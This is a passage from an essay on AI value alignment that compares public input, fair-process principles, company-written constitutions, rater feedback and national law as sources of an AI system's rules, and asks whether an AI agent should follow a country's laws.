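In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The organisers aimed for a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules online and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on rules that had support across groups with different opinions. It called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

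This gave ordinary people more influence than they usually have over an AI system, but Anthropic and its partner still made all three of the decisions Baum describes. They gave standing only to American adults, so the landlord and her applicants would have had no chance of being selected. Random selection treats everyone in the population equally, but it can't determine which population to use. Anthropic and its partner also chose to measure people's views by their votes on short statements, and to look for agreement across groups and not just for a majority. The seventeen would probably like that last choice, and the twenty-three might question it.

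Public input can also be manipulated. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum warns that people could try to change a society's values, or even its membership, to influence an AI system that follows those values. Laws can be manipulated too, as American legislators showed when they redrew districts in 2025 and 2026.

### Principles from a fair process

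In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject two common targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They think both give too little guidance when an AI system deals with several people who want different things. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, these approaches also ignore the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect, who have different beliefs about value. The alternative is to align AI systems with principles that fair processes produce.

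This account best explains the complaint of the rejected applicants, who have a claim to fair treatment even though the agent works for someone else. But the account is a version of fair proceduralism, so it faces the regress objection in its original form. People who disagree about the landlord's instructions may also disagree about what process for judging them would be fair and who should take part. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also raises the question of who should set the rules, and answers that they should come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them.

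Gabriel and Keeling could reply, as Estlund and Christiano do, that a principle can be correct even though some people reject it. This would stop the regress, but a developer that acted on the reply would be relying on its own view of which processes are fair.

### Documents that companies write

In practice, AI companies write most of the rules. Claude's original constitution, published in 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues complain that some of its values conflicted and that it gave little guidance about what to do when they did. Anthropic tried to correct this in a revised constitution in 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks rules and instructions in a "chain of command" and requires the models to comply with applicable laws, but someone still has to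 decide which laws apply.

These documents avoid the regress by having the company decide. They are quick to write and easy to change, and people can at least read and criticize the published versions. A company can also include values that no law contains, such as kindness. But its right to decide comes from owning the system, and that gives the landlord's applicants no reason to accept the result.

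Written principles also need interpreting. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares judges with the people who rate an AI system's answers, because both have to apply abstract principles that are ambiguous or conflict. A rater who cares most about reducing a patient's anxiety may prefer a different answer than a rater who puts another principle first. The paper argues that current methods give raters too much discretion, with too little scrutiny. Judges have discretion too, but they usually have to explain their decisions in public, and a higher court can overrule them.

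Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and written constitutions all fail to give political legitimacy to an AI system's controversial outputs when people reasonably disagree about morality. If they are right, these alternatives to law need a better answer to the regress as much as law does.

### Is law still the better choice?

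The sources differ in who has a say, who decides that, and what people can do if they object.

| Source of values | Who has a say | Who decides who has a say | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's law | Its voters, through representatives | Its existing law, once the developer has picked the country | Vote, sue, campaign |
| Public input | The people sampled | The organisers | Ask for another exercise |
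| Feedback from raters | The raters | The developer | Complain or use another product |
| A company's document | Its authors and anyone they consult | The developer | Complain or use another product |
| An ideal fair process | Everyone with a relevant claim | Whoever describes the process | Argue for another description |

The best argument for law starts from the fact that all five sources depend on someone's disputed choice, so the regress is no reason to abandon law for one of the others. A legal system also answers Baum's three questions, with rules about who may vote, how they vote and how to count the votes. These answers are often bad, as they were in Switzerland in 1959. But people who dislike them can use elections and courts to change them, and the developer can't stop them. By contrast, a company could keep a rule in its own document even if 60% of Americans came to reject it.

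Designating a country's laws also leaves the developer with less control than writing its own document does. The developer still chooses the country, but it doesn't write that country's laws on fraud, housing and privacy, and it can't easily claim that they contain whatever suits it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people agree much more about where to find the law than about where to find the right morality, and that courts can give a final ruling on a legal dispute. The Virginia case supports the point about final rulings in particular, because it ended with a ruling that the losing side respected. People have no comparable way to end a moral argument, such as one about kindness.

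The best argument against using a legal system is that these advantages don't carry over to other countries. A law has a claim on the people of a country because they could vote on it, have long accepted it, or benefit from living under it. None of this gives it a claim on an applicant abroad who is rejected by an agent that follows it. When the developer applies one country's law to people elsewhere, they are in the same position as the club's guests. They can't vote to repeal the law, and they may have less influence over it than over a company that wants their money.

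Even in its own country, a law's authority over people concerns what they must do. It doesn't follow that an AI system which advises people, teaches children or summarises the news should share the majority's values. Citizens who lose a vote can normally go on arguing that the majority was wrong. They would be worse off if the AI systems they used to argue treated the majority's decision as the truth. A company could at least use its own document to instruct the system to help both sides.

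This argument seems right about law as a source of values, but it mostly doesn't apply to law as a limit. The landlord can't complain that her agent won't forge a reference, because she had no right to forge it herself. She has a better complaint if the agent enforces the law of a country she has never visited. A developer that uses law as a limit should therefore use the law of the place where the agent's actions take effect, unless there is a good reason not to. It should also publish its choice of laws, as Kolt and colleagues recommend, because people can't contest a choice they don't know about.

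Choosing which legal system an AI should follow is easiest for agents that work for the government, which is where O'Keefe and colleagues most want law-following AI. An agent that works for the American government has an obvious legal system to follow, and that system usually already governs the people the agent could harm most. But there would still be disputes about how to interpret the law. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to refuse to follow one.
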